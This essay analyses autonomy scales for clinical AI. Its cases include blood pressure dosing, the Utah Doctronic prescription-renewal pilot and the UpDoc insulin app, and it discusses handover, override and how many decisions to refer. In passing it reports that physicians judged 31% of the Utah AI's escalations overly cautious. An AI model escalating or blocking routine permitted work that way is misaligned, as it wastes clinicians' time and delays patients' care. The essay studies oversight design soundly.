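NYU Langone Health uses a Level 2 system. Its home blood pressure programme includes an AI assistant, but a person still makes the dose changes, according to MedCity News (2026). Devin Mann, NYU's director of digital health innovation, expects the programme to change doses without a person within five years.

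### From approving every change to handling exceptions

Suppose a clinic has 400 patients whose doses are due for adjustment once a month. At Level 2, a clinician makes 400 decisions a month. At Level 3, if one patient in 50 crosses a safety threshold, the clinician makes eight, and the other 392 patients follow instructions from the algorithm that no one has reviewed.

Safety at Level 3 therefore depends heavily on the choice of thresholds. A limit on blood pressure would identify a patient whose pressure has dropped too far, but some blood pressure drugs also disturb potassium levels, which have to be checked with a blood test. A doctor approving a dose at Level 2 might remember to order that test, but at Level 3 the algorithm must already include it. The scale does not specify who approves the algorithm or how soon a clinician must respond once a patient crosses a threshold.

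Level 4 removes clinician oversight and also lets the AI start new drugs, which it could not do at Level 3. The scale therefore has no obvious place for an AI that starts drugs under supervision, or for one that only adjusts existing doses without oversight.

### The evidence for each level

PHTI places most products on the market at Levels 1 and 2, and cites two randomised trials for both levels together. Hicks and colleagues (2008) tested computerised decision support for managing blood pressure, and the report cites their trial for better adherence to guidelines. Samal and colleagues (2024) tested decision support in patients who also had chronic kidney disease, and the report cites their trial for modest reductions in blood pressure.

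The report also cites these trials as part of the growing case for Levels 3 and 4, but they are weak support because, like the Kenyan trial, they tested software that assisted clinicians. A dangerous dose that a doctor would reject at Level 2 might reach the patient at Level 3.

For Level 3, the report cites pilots of autonomous coaching that lowered blood pressure. The supporting study, by Leitner and colleagues in 2024, had a single arm, with no comparison group. People tend to join such studies when their readings are high, and high readings often fall by themselves, so it is hard to know how much the coaching contributed. The study also provides little evidence about AI that prescribes, because the program gave lifestyle guidance, and advice to walk more is much less likely to hurt someone than an instruction to double a dose.

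Level 4 has no evidence at all. The report calls it hypothetical and states that "no FDA-cleared product operates without oversight".

### Asking for more evidence at higher levels

The workshop proposed requiring stronger evidence for riskier tools. In the report's example, the developer of an assistive tool might only need to check retrospectively whether its recommendations were clinically appropriate. A tool that starts treatment by itself might need prospective monitoring with explicit "safety floors", such as a limit on adverse events, that could tighten if more patients came to harm.

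This example covers the ends of the scale better than the middle, because a Level 3 system adjusts treatment but doesn't start it, and so falls between the two requirements. Prospective monitoring is a less strict requirement than a randomised trial. Participants disagreed about how much evidence to require, and thought trials might not be feasible for every new version of a model. Some suggested approaches outside device rules, such as licensing AI.

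Participants agreed more readily that AI should be judged against the care patients actually receive, because only about half of patients get care that follows guidelines. This comparison seems right for deciding whether patients would be better off. It also means that the same system could be good enough for a county without doctors but not for a teaching hospital, so a claim that a system is "proven at Level 3" would need to include the place.

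PHTI also describes a way to reuse evidence. A company would validate its dose-adjustment logic once, and later products using the same logic would only have to show that they conform to it. That conflicts with another view from the same workshop, that evidence should cover the whole workflow. A sound dosing rule can still give a bad instruction if a new voice interface transcribes a reading of 118 as 180.

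### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets an AI from Doctronic, a telehealth company, renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Despite its title, the document is a signed contract. It took effect in October 2025 for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

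A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a prescription database, and refers the case to a physician if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses, laboratory tests and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It refers complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

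The AI may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The list of roughly 190 permitted drugs includes common blood pressure treatments such as amlodipine and lisinopril. PHTI describes the renewals as low-risk and lists pain drugs among the exclusions, but the original list includes ibuprofen and naproxen for pain. It also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a mistaken renewal of either could contribute to a serious bleed.

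Physician review loosens in three phases. The table adds the nearest level on the blood pressure scale.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review of renewals | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every one, before it goes to the pharmacy | 2 |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every one, afterwards | 3 |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% each month, afterwards | 3 |

As with the referral letter, Doctronic's software does the same job in every phase and only its permission changes, which makes it autonomous AI from Phase Two on. It fits Level 3 only approximately because it can renew a dose but not change it. Even in Phase Three, it does not reach Level 4, because physicians still handle the escalated cases and review a sample of the rest.

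Officials and analysts have used different words for the same arrangement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes Phase Three as semi-autonomous, which on the blood pressure scale would mean that a clinician approves everything. PHTI wrote in February that the pilot worked "without any human involvement", although a physician was signing every renewal.

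The patient numbers are small for detecting rare harm. If reviewers found no serious errors in 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, using the usual 95% confidence limit of three divided by the number of patients. After 1,250 patients with no serious errors, the limit would be about 0.24%. From then on, sampling 5–10% of renewals would miss most individual errors, though it could reveal an error that occurred often.

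### Results so far

About three months in, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and the state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

Results from the first five months came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the other 9%. They thought 31% of the escalations were overly cautious.

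At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and a physician would hesitate over about 65 of them. In Phase One, the patient waits while the physician finds out more, whereas in Phase Two those 65 prescriptions would already have gone to the pharmacy.

The state also published a more favourable figure. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. Because only the doubtful cases got a second review, it could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer check would also have sent some approved renewals to a second physician.

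The reviewers were all Doctronic's own physicians, and they worked with information the AI had gathered. The state has since started an independent evaluation. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. This is reassuring about the AI's judgment on the facts it collected, but much less so about whether it asked for all the facts it needed.

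The state also worried about missing facts. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record, and the slides list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot. Another change removed one drug from the permitted list. The doctor who first prescribed a drug may not know it has been renewed, since Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell her. If they don't, she can't override the renewal, even if she knows of a reason to stop the drug.

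### The dispute over the later phases

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewals require a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision. That reason was sound for Phase One but does not apply to Phases Two and Three, which remove that safeguard.

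The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected in May that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", the risk that a vendor will later change an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. The agreement leaves some room for this because the director of the state office can amend the safety plan in writing.

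Accounts of the plan for Phase Two conflict. The contract requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If sampling began that early, the pilot would lose most of the evidence it was meant to collect before Phase Three.

Seven months in, the pilot was still in Phase One, so its published results are about a Level 2 system and contain no direct evidence of what happens when the AI sends a renewal without review. Utah has started trying other systems without that evidence. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the experiment also included pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI.

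### UpDoc and insulin

UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is closer to Level 3 as the scale defines it, although it adjusts insulin, not blood pressure drugs. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that the company describes the app as the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models. The company announced its FDA clearance on June 25, 2026. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports that the app was cleared on December 23, 2025, so the clearance came before the blood pressure scale was published.

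FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* sets out the division of work. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the algorithm for adjusting the dose. The clinician also sets safety protocols for non-emergency high or low blood sugar. Patients report their readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, or connect a glucose monitor. The software calculates the insulin instructions and gives them to the patient. The summary describes no step at which a clinician approves each instruction.

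Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that in UpDoc a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model handles the conversation. Under the 2021 treatment scale's argument about precise human specifications, UpDoc would hardly count as autonomous, because it carries out a plan that a doctor has written. That doesn't matter on the blood pressure scale, because Level 3 requires an approved algorithm, and the patient changes the dose without waiting for a clinician.

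The FDA cleared the product on modest evidence. Its summary marks clinical studies as "not applicable". The company submitted software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely, and the agency found it equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin system with the same intended use. This resembles the workshop's idea of reusing validated logic, and it leaves the same gap because the conversation is new. The term "language model" does not appear in the summary.

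The FDA agreed in advance to several kinds of update to UpDoc, including a higher maximum dose that clinicians can set and new features for mealtime insulin. The company must not change the dosing logic or the core clinical decisions, so UpDoc should remain at Level 3 even if it takes on more of a patient's insulin treatment.

### Whether any cleared product works without oversight

UpDoc is consistent with the report's statement about FDA-cleared products, because a clinician has to prescribe it, set its limits and keep track of the patient, and it cannot start insulin by itself. But the statement is easy to misread. If "oversight" meant that a clinician approves each dose, UpDoc would have made the statement false two months before the report came out, and d-Nav may have done so earlier. Outside prescribing, IDx-DR has given results without a specialist's interpretation since 2018.

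The statement also doesn't cover Doctronic, which operates under a state waiver. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the FDA told Politico in January that the pilot was outside its purview. By July the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic could therefore reach Phase Three and renew most prescriptions without a physician seeing them, and it would still be true that no FDA-cleared product works without oversight.

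## One patient's treatment placed on each scale

The scales are easier to compare using an invented case in which the patient and drug stay the same while the AI's permissions change. A 58-year-old man takes 5 mg of amlodipine a day for high blood pressure. Over two weeks his home readings average 152/94 mm Hg, which is too high, and an AI proposes 10 mg, the usual maximum dose. His clinic can choose between four versions of the software.

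- The display version shows the doctor the average and the trend, without the proposal.
- The approval version recommends 10 mg, and nothing changes until the doctor agrees.
- The watched version tells the patient to take 10 mg. A clinician watches the readings and instructions continuously and can step in at any time.
- The on-call version also tells the patient to take 10 mg, but nobody watches. It calls a clinician only when it needs one.

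The versions differ most clearly in what happens if the clinician does nothing. The patient stays on 5 mg with the display and approval versions, but starts taking 10 mg the next morning with the watched and on-call versions.

### The level each version receives

The table below places the four versions on the 2020 *Lancet Digital Health* scale, the 2021 treatment scale, the 2025 language model scale and the 2026 blood pressure scale. It also introduces two more schemes. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sorts agents into levels A0 to A3 by whether they only suggest, draft for sign-off, act through safety checks or act autonomously. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, proposed Levels 0 to 5 for dental AI, drawing on J3016 and on scales for medical robots. The dentistry row is only an analogy, since Shujaat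 did not write the levels for blood pressure treatment.

| Scale | Display | Approval | Watched | On-call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 *Lancet Digital Health* | 1 | 2 | Not stated | 3 |
| 2021 treatment | 0 or 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2025 language model | 1 | 2 or 3 | Outside the scale | Outside the scale |
| 2026 blood pressure | 1 | 2 | Not stated | 3 |
| Healthcare agents | A0 | A0 or A1 | A2 | A2 or A3 |
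| 2026 dentistry (by analogy) | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The 2020 row is based on the level names, which Verdicchio and Perin list, and on the Comment's statement that a clinician is the backup at Level 3. The names "data presentation" and "clinical decision support" fit the display and approval versions well. Neither the names nor the text makes clear where an AI belongs if it acts while someone watches.

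The display version is a borderline case on the 2021 scale. In their table, Festor and colleagues define Level 1 as AI that suggests decisions, which a chart of readings does not do, but their text includes any AI whose output clinicians can see. The approval version fits Level 1 under both descriptions. However, Level 2 also covers continuously reviewed recommendations, so similar software could reach Level 2 in intensive care, where doses change through the day and an expert checks every one.

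Ye and colleagues would put the approval version at Level 2 if it only writes advice, and at Level 3 if it also drafts the order and queues it for signature. The watched and on-call versions fall outside their scale because neither waits for sign-off.

For healthcare agents, A2 allows limited actions that pass through "gates", such as automatic policy checks, but requires explicit human authorization for high-risk actions. If the clinic classed every dose increase as high-risk, the watched version would have to wait for permission, in effect becoming the approval version. The on-call version could be at A2 or A3, depending on whether each dose change has to pass through a gate.

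On the dental scale, a plain chart is a passive tool at Level 0, and a chart that highlights worrying readings is at Level 1. The watched version resembles Level 3, where the AI carries out a task that a clinician has started and can interrupt. The on-call version resembles Level 4, where the AI runs the process itself and escalates exceptions.

Zhu and colleagues' three levels are harder to apply. The approval version could be at Level 1 or 2, depending on how much work the AI does before the doctor reviews it. Software that changes one drug's dose without review falls between Levels 2 and 3, as ChestLink does.

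The blood pressure scale may have no level for continuous watching because there would be little to watch. Amlodipine takes about a week of daily doses to reach a steady concentration in the blood, whereas a drug that raises blood pressure in intensive care works within minutes. Continuous watching therefore suits an infusion pump but would be odd for a daily tablet.

Having people watch thousands of patients at home would also be expensive. PHTI reports a similar concern from its workshop on mental health chatbots, that human review of every message would not scale, and suggests AI-assisted monitoring. If a second AI did the watching here, the watched version would no longer meet the 2021 definition of Level 2, which requires a human expert.

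### Why level numbers do not transfer

The approval version is at Level 1 on the 2021 scale and Level 2 on the blood pressure scale, although the software and the doctor's job are the same. Festor and colleagues start with AI that gives advice, so advice gets the lowest number above zero. PHTI starts with a device that only displays trends, so advice is at Level 2.

This could cause trouble in a hospital whose policy allows AI up to Level 2 without special permission. If the committee that wrote the policy was using the blood pressure scale, it meant that a doctor must approve every dose change. A department that knew only the 2021 scale could install the watched version, believing it was following the policy, and the patient would be taking 10 mg before anyone had approved it. On the language model scale, the same policy would not even allow the software to save a draft order.

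Level 3 varies even more. On the language model scale, it means an AI that queues an order for the doctor to sign, while on the blood pressure scale it means one that changes the dose with nobody watching. A developer could truthfully advertise good results for its "Level 3" software to a clinic that wants an AI to change doses while a doctor is on call, even if the software had only been tested on drafting orders for a doctor to check.

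No simple rule converts one scale's numbers into another's. Adding one to the 2021 level gives the right blood pressure level for the approval version but not for the on-call version, which is at Level 3 on both scales. The watched version has a number on the 2021 scale but none on the blood pressure scale.

The same level number can have different requirements on the two scales. If an on-call version called the doctor whenever the patient's blood pressure crossed a limit, but had no measure of its own uncertainty, it would qualify for Level 3 on the blood pressure scale but not on the 2021 scale.

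No scale places the approval version above the watched version, or the watched version above the on-call version. The scales differ in where their numbering starts and in which arrangements have their own level.

It is therefore more useful to compare where each scale crosses from assistive to autonomous AI, since a dose can then change without a clinician's approval. This happens between Levels 2 and 3 on the blood pressure and dental scales, and between A1 and A2 on the scale for healthcare agents. On the 2021 scale, it happens within Level 2, which includes both assistive and autonomous AI. The language model scale ends before this point. A hospital that wanted a doctor to approve every dose would do better to write that in its policy than to give a level number.

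### Who does each step at each level

The next table divides the work into the four steps of a clinical decision. It leaves out levels with no AI, where people do everything. "Not the AI" means that a scale excludes the AI from a step without specifying who does it.

| Scale and level | Gathers data | Interprets | Recommends | Signs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 scale, 1–4 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
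| 2020 scale, 5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No clinician |
| 2021 treatment, 1 | Not stated | Not stated | AI | Clinician |
| 2021 treatment, 2 | Not stated | Not stated | AI | Not required; clinician watches |
| 2021 treatment, 3 | Not stated | Not stated | AI | No clinician |
| 2021 treatment, 4 | Not stated | Not stated | AI | No clinician |
| Language model, 0 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
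| Language model, 1 | AI, from records | Not the AI | Not the AI | Not stated |
| Language model, 2 | AI, from records | AI | AI | Clinician |
| Language model, 3 | AI, from records | AI | AI | Clinician |
| Blood pressure, 1 | Not stated | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician |
| Blood pressure, 2 | Not stated | AI | AI | Clinician |
| Blood pressure, 3 | Not stated | Not stated | AI | No clinician for each change |
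| Blood pressure, 4 | Not stated | Not stated | AI | No clinician |

Only the language model scale assigns data gathering to anyone, and only for information already in the patient's record. None of the scales specifies who takes a blood pressure reading or who makes sure it is right.

Yet a bad reading can undermine all the later steps. Suppose the patient took half his readings with a good arm cuff and half with a wrist monitor resting in his lap, which makes the pressure look too high. If his systolic pressure (the upper number) averaged 136 on the arm and 168 on the wrist, the overall average would be 152. The arm readings suggest that 5 mg is nearly enough, but a doctor who sees only the overall average would probably approve 10 mg. The approval version would have the same level whether or not it told her about the wrist monitor.

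Safavi-Naini and colleagues warn that errors in the first steps carry forward into all later reasoning. Ye and colleagues report that tools for extracting facts from clinical notes often miss negations. If a tool missed the "not" in "not taking amlodipine", the system could treat the note as evidence that 5 mg has failed, when the right response would be to ask why the patient stopped.

Data gathering is also changing quickly. PHTI reports that the FDA cleared the first cuffless blood pressure monitor in July 2025, and expects such devices to supply the continuous data that more advanced AI needs. A clinic that switched from two cuff readings a day to continuous measurement would give its AI very different evidence, but the software's autonomy level would stay the same.

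The scales also tend to merge interpretation with recommendation. At Level 2 of the blood pressure scale, the AI "analyzes readings and recommends medication adjustments", and at Level 1 of the 2021 scale it suggests a decision. For this patient, the interpretation is that 5 mg is not controlling his blood pressure, and the recommendation is to double the dose. A doctor who accepted the interpretation could reasonably add a second drug instead, especially if his ankles had already begun to swell, a side effect of amlodipine that is more common at higher doses.

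The interpretation also depends on a target, and the scales do not specify who sets it. PHTI points out that blood pressure thresholds in steps of 10 mm Hg reflect the limits of measuring by hand, and that AI could allow finer ones. If a developer lowered the target slightly in an update, the software would classify more patients as uncontrolled and propose more dose increases, but its level of autonomy would stay the same.

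Most of the scales separate their levels by who approves the AI's decisions and who monitors them, and the 2021 scale puts more weight on monitoring. Its table assigns the "final decision" at Level 2 to a human, although the AI can already be changing doses. When the clinician monitors these changes instead of approving them first, "final decision" must mean that she can overrule the AI, since the patient may have taken the tablet before she responds.

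The language model scale uses sign-off differently. At both Levels 2 and 3, the AI interprets and recommends and a clinician signs off, so the two levels look identical in the table. They differ in whether the AI can use tools and prepare the order itself, which none of the four steps covers.

### Interpreting alone without being able to order

A single number works worst when an AI is autonomous at one step and has no authority at the next. For example, IDx-DR, which *Meeting the Moment* describes as autonomous, interprets photographs of the retina by itself but cannot order an injection or laser treatment.

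On the 2021 scale, IDx-DR could be at Level 3 or higher for reading photographs, because nobody checks its reading. For treatment, it is closer to Level 1, because an eye specialist makes the decision. Averaging the two would give Level 2, which describes a human continuously watching the system, and that happens in neither step.

The invented clinic could have the same problem with a fifth version of its software. This version labels each patient's blood pressure "controlled" or "uncontrolled" in the record without anyone checking, but it cannot suggest or order a drug. It does more than display readings, so it is above Level 1 of the blood pressure scale. It does not fit Level 2, because it recommends nothing and no clinician approves its labels, or Level 3, because it cannot change a dose.

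Giving the system a low level because it cannot prescribe would understate the risk. If a fault makes it label the 58-year-old "controlled", and the clinic invites only "uncontrolled" patients for a review, no doctor sees his readings and he stays on 5 mg. A rule that a doctor must sign every prescription would not help him, because it applies only once a prescription has been proposed.

Systems that interpret without recommending are probably common. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, a systematic review, found that the systems it studied focused more on predicting what would happen than on working out what to do about it. A scale that treats interpretation and recommendation as one step therefore fits many of these systems poorly.

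The same difficulty arises in robotics. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots in clinical care, applies the label "task-based autonomy" both to a robot that performs thyroid ultrasound scans and to one that repairs the aorta. The ultrasound robot mainly gathers data for clinicians to interpret. The aortic robot carries out a treatment under a surgeon's supervision, and its first human study had only four patients. The shared label does not reflect the difference in risk between a poor image and an injury to a major blood vessel.

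### Rating each step separately

One remedy is to rate each step separately. The idea goes back at least to 2000, when Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rated four stages of automation individually, and it has reappeared in several of the newest medical proposals. Shujaat classifies functions instead of whole devices, because one dental system may have different levels for perception, planning and execution. Wu and colleagues want developers to assign and test autonomy one task at a time.

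Safavi-Naini and colleagues go furthest, since they assign the AI's authority separately at each of seven stages of reasoning. With the four simpler steps, the clinic could describe its labelling version like this:

- Data gathering: the AI collects readings from the home monitor, and nobody checks them first.
- Interpretation: the AI labels the patient, and nobody checks the label before it takes effect.
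- Recommendation: the doctor chooses the treatment.
- Sign-off: the doctor signs any prescription.

This description makes the weak point much easier to see than "Level 1" or "Level 2" would. No one will notice if a patient is wrongly marked "controlled", so the clinic could have a nurse check a sample of the patients with that label.

Separate ratings would also let the clinic apply different standards to different steps. Safavi-Naini and colleagues argue that automation needs better performance than augmentation, and that it suits knowledge people can write down as explicit rules. They would keep human judgement where a decision involves the patient's preferences or a trade-off between values, and they want more oversight where a mistake is hard to reverse. Averaging the readings is a good candidate for automation. Choosing between a higher dose and a second drug is a weaker one, because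 it depends partly on whether the patient minds swollen ankles more than an extra tablet. However, he can go back to 5 mg if the higher dose does not suit him.

PHTI's report already has the beginnings of this approach. Its suggested measures for autonomous hypertension care include how often the AI reconciles a patient's medicines, whether it detects high-risk patients and how accurately it adjusts doses. These correspond fairly well to gathering data, interpreting it and recommending treatment. A developer could report results for each, even though the blood pressure scale gives the product only one number.

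The remedy has drawbacks. If each of the first three steps has three options (a clinician alone, an AI with a clinician's check, or an AI alone) and sign-off is either required or not, there are 54 possible profiles. A purchasing committee could not easily rank them, and much of the appeal of a single scale is that people can remember it. Shujaat acknowledges that his framework has not been empirically validated, so there is little evidence yet that clinicians would rate a system's functions consistently.

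The ratings also depend on each other. In the approval version, the doctor signs off, but she relies on an average that the AI has calculated and may know nothing about the wrist monitor. Her signature is therefore a weaker safeguard than if she had seen the readings herself. Safavi-Naini and colleagues recognise that the design of a screen can also give an AI more influence in practice than its formal rating allows. If the approval version showed a large green "Approve 10 mg" button and hid the readings behind three menus, many doctors would treat it as automation even though its official rating would still be augmentation.

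A profile of the four steps would also lose the existing scales' distinction between the watched and on-call versions, because in both the AI gathers, interprets and recommends, and nobody signs off beforehand. The clinic would have to add who is watching and who acts if the AI cannot handle the case. Wu and colleagues recommend a fuller description that includes the autonomy level, the limits of the task, the human's role, the actions the robot may take, what triggers escalation and the remaining risk.

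The survey of healthcare agents makes a smaller change, keeping one autonomy level but pairing it with a separate range of risk tiers. The range is R0 to R2 for agents that only suggest and R1 to R3 for those that act through gates. A clinic could then treat two A2 AIs differently if one adjusted amlodipine and the other a blood thinner. This would not help with the labelling version, because its autonomy varies from one step to the next.

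A short written profile is probably worth the extra effort for most clinics, with a level added only as shorthand and always with the name of its scale. "Level 2 on the blood pressure scale" is at least clear about sign-off, but "Level 2" alone could describe a patient still taking 5 mg or one who has already started on 10 mg.

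## Handover and override in the scales and in practice

A clinic that has listed who does each step must still decide what happens when its AI cannot handle a case. J3016 is fairly specific about this at Level 3, but the medical scales leave most of the details open.

### Who has to come, and how soon

A handover can start because the AI's confidence is low, because a patient's measurement crosses a limit, or because the case falls outside the AI's operating domain. With the 58-year-old on amlodipine, the AI might have low confidence in his readings, his systolic pressure might drop below 100, or he might develop kidney failure when the software was designed only for people with healthy kidneys.

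| Scale | What triggers a handover | Who must be available | How quickly | Override at the top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 *Lancet Digital Health* | Not stated | A clinician, as backup at Level 3 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2021 treatment | The AI's own uncertainty (Level 3) | Clinicians who can respond | Soon enough for the task; no figure | Not stated; no human backup |
| 2025 language model | The AI may decline to answer | A clinician, to sign off | Not stated | Yes, by refusing to sign |
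| Zhu and colleagues | "Exceptions" (Level 3) | A human | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2026 blood pressure | The patient crosses a safety threshold (Level 3) | A clinician | Not stated | Not stated; no clinician oversight |
| 2026 dentistry | A checkpoint (Levels 3 and 4) or an exception (Level 4) | A supervising dentist | Not stated | Not stated; review afterwards |

The 2021 scale and the blood pressure scale use different triggers for handover, and each would miss problems that the other catches. An AI that relied only on its own uncertainty could confidently keep raising a dose while the patient's pressure fell too far. An AI that relied only on a blood pressure limit would not hand over when it had to choose between two conflicting monitors, as long as the average stayed in range.

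None of the six scales lists leaving the operating domain as a separate trigger. Shujaat mentions out-of-domain events, but as something the supervising dentist should notice and interrupt, which makes them a matter for override. Software could easily check some limits itself, however, such as whether the patient is under 18.

The operating domain is more prominent in *BehaviorSFT* (2025), whose six levels for clinical AI agents have nearly the same names as the driving levels. At its Level 3, the AI makes some decisions within a limited domain while the clinician monitors both the AI and the clinical environment, much as a driver must monitor the car and the road at Level 2. At its Level 4, the AI can adjust doses without oversight for extended periods in "most situations" within its domain, whereas a Level 4 car must be able to bring itself to safety in every situation within its domain.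 If a clinician has to handle the other situations, this level is closer to Level 3 in driving, and a reader who relied on the names would expect too little of the clinician at both levels.

Some services specify response times more precisely than the scales do. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or stop the conversation and take over. They also describe ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India. If it can't answer, it passes the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

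The scales also don't specify what information the clinician should receive. A doctor who gets a message about the man on amlodipine needs his readings, his current dose, the proposed dose and the reason the AI stopped. If the message leaves out the reason, she may approve 10 mg without learning that the AI stopped because the readings might be unreliable.

The scales also don't specify what the AI should do if nobody answers. Keeping the patient on 5 mg until the morning would usually be reasonable. But with a drug that supports blood pressure in intensive care, neither keeping the dose unchanged nor stopping the drug is obviously safe.

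At the top level, only the language model scale clearly preserves override, because a clinician still has to sign off on everything. The other scales neither forbid override nor provide for it. By contrast, J3016 lets a Level 5 car have ordinary controls, and the American billing codes for AI mention override in their definitions. At Level 4 of the blood pressure scale, a doctor who saw a patient about swollen ankles could presumably still stop his amlodipine, but if the AI prescribed it again the next morning, her override would have lasted only a day. A useful rule would therefore state whether a clinician may override the AI and how long her decision stands.

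### Checkpoints in the dentistry scale

At Level 3 of Shujaat's scale for dental AI, the AI carries out a task that the dentist has started, but it must stop at a checkpoint before any irreversible step. The other scales have no handover of this kind. In one example, a dentist approves the position of an implant and a robot guides the drilling along the approved path. The robot has automatic safety stops, and the dentist can interrupt it at any time.

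The checkpoint depends on the next step, so it applies even when the AI's confidence is high and the patient's measurements look normal. It can therefore catch errors that the 2021 and blood pressure triggers would miss. It also directs the clinician's attention to the steps where a mistake would be hardest to repair. Shujaat contrasts the staging of orthodontic aligners with surgery on bone. A dentist can replace a badly planned aligner but cannot put back bone that a robot has drilled away.

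A checkpoint is in effect a sign-off in the middle of an otherwise autonomous task, so it has the usual weakness of sign-off, that the clinician may approve without looking. The dentist's duty to watch between checkpoints has a similar weakness. Shujaat considers the main risk at Level 3 to be "supervisory neglect", in which a clinician can override the system but does not do so when something goes wrong.

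The protection weakens higher up the scale. Level 4 still has checkpoints, escalation protocols and an audit log, but Shujaat does not tie the checkpoints to irreversible steps. Level 5 requires no real-time approval, although his checklist describes failures at that level as "potentially irreversible". His Level 5 example is a mobile dental unit that diagnoses and treats people in remote places under remote oversight. If the unit pulled a tooth, later review could not undo the extraction. He regards Level 5 as largely conceptual, but keeping the checkpoint rule there would have few drawbacks and would be more consistent.

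*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a broader set of triggers for hospitals that use language models. A decision would get more review if it was urgent or hard to reverse, if an error could do serious harm, if the AI was uncertain or disagreed with the clinician, or if bias could plausibly distort the recommendation. Reversible tasks with little uncertainty would need only a brief check. Routine work that the hospital had delegated to the AI would go back to a clinician if data were missing, the patient's condition changed, or the case fell outside the protocol. This last rule is an operating-domain trigger, which the scales lack.

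They also want hospitals to track how often clinicians override the AI or bypass the safeguards, and to reserve mandatory pauses for high-risk decisions so that staff don't learn to ignore them. Nobody has tested the framework as a whole. An override rate near zero could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

### How many decisions to refer

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 dose decisions in a month, and 20 of them are wrong. It refers the 50 it rates least certain to a clinician, including 12 of the wrong ones. The other 8 errors take effect without review, and 38 of the referrals are unnecessary because the AI's dose is right.

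This AI is fairly good at identifying its own mistakes. If it had picked 50 decisions at random, only one would have been wrong on average. The clinic can choose how uncertain the AI must be before it refers a case. The table shows what might happen at four settings, again with invented numbers.

| Decisions referred | Wrong decisions among them | Errors that take effect unreviewed | Unnecessary referrals |
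|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 50 | 12 | 8 | 38 |
| 150 | 16 | 4 | 134 |
| 400 | 19 | 1 | 381 |

Raising referrals from 50 to 150 a month catches four more errors, at 25 extra reviews per error. Going from 150 to 400 catches only three more, at about 83 extra reviews each. If a review takes five minutes, the clinician's monthly work rises from about 4 hours at 50 referrals to more than 33 hours at 400. The extra time may be worth it for a blood thinner, where a missed error could cause a fatal bleed, but not for a moisturiser. A single threshold for every drug would therefore be a poor choice.

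An AI agent that sorts readings from patients at home makes a similar trade-off. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), it rated 22.5% of cases as more urgent than the majority verdict and 8.1% as less urgent. Two physicians independently reviewed the 17 largest disagreements and supported the agent's escalation in 88–94% of them. It escalated some cases because systolic pressure had swung by more than 50 mm Hg, even though the latest reading was harmless. Others involved patients with complex conditions whom no clinician had contacted for weeks.

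Some referrals that seem unnecessary may therefore be sensible. But the 17 cases were the most extreme, so they don't show whether the smaller disagreements were equally justified. A threshold set with good intentions can still waste a good deal of physicians' time, as Doctronic's overly cautious escalations did in Utah.

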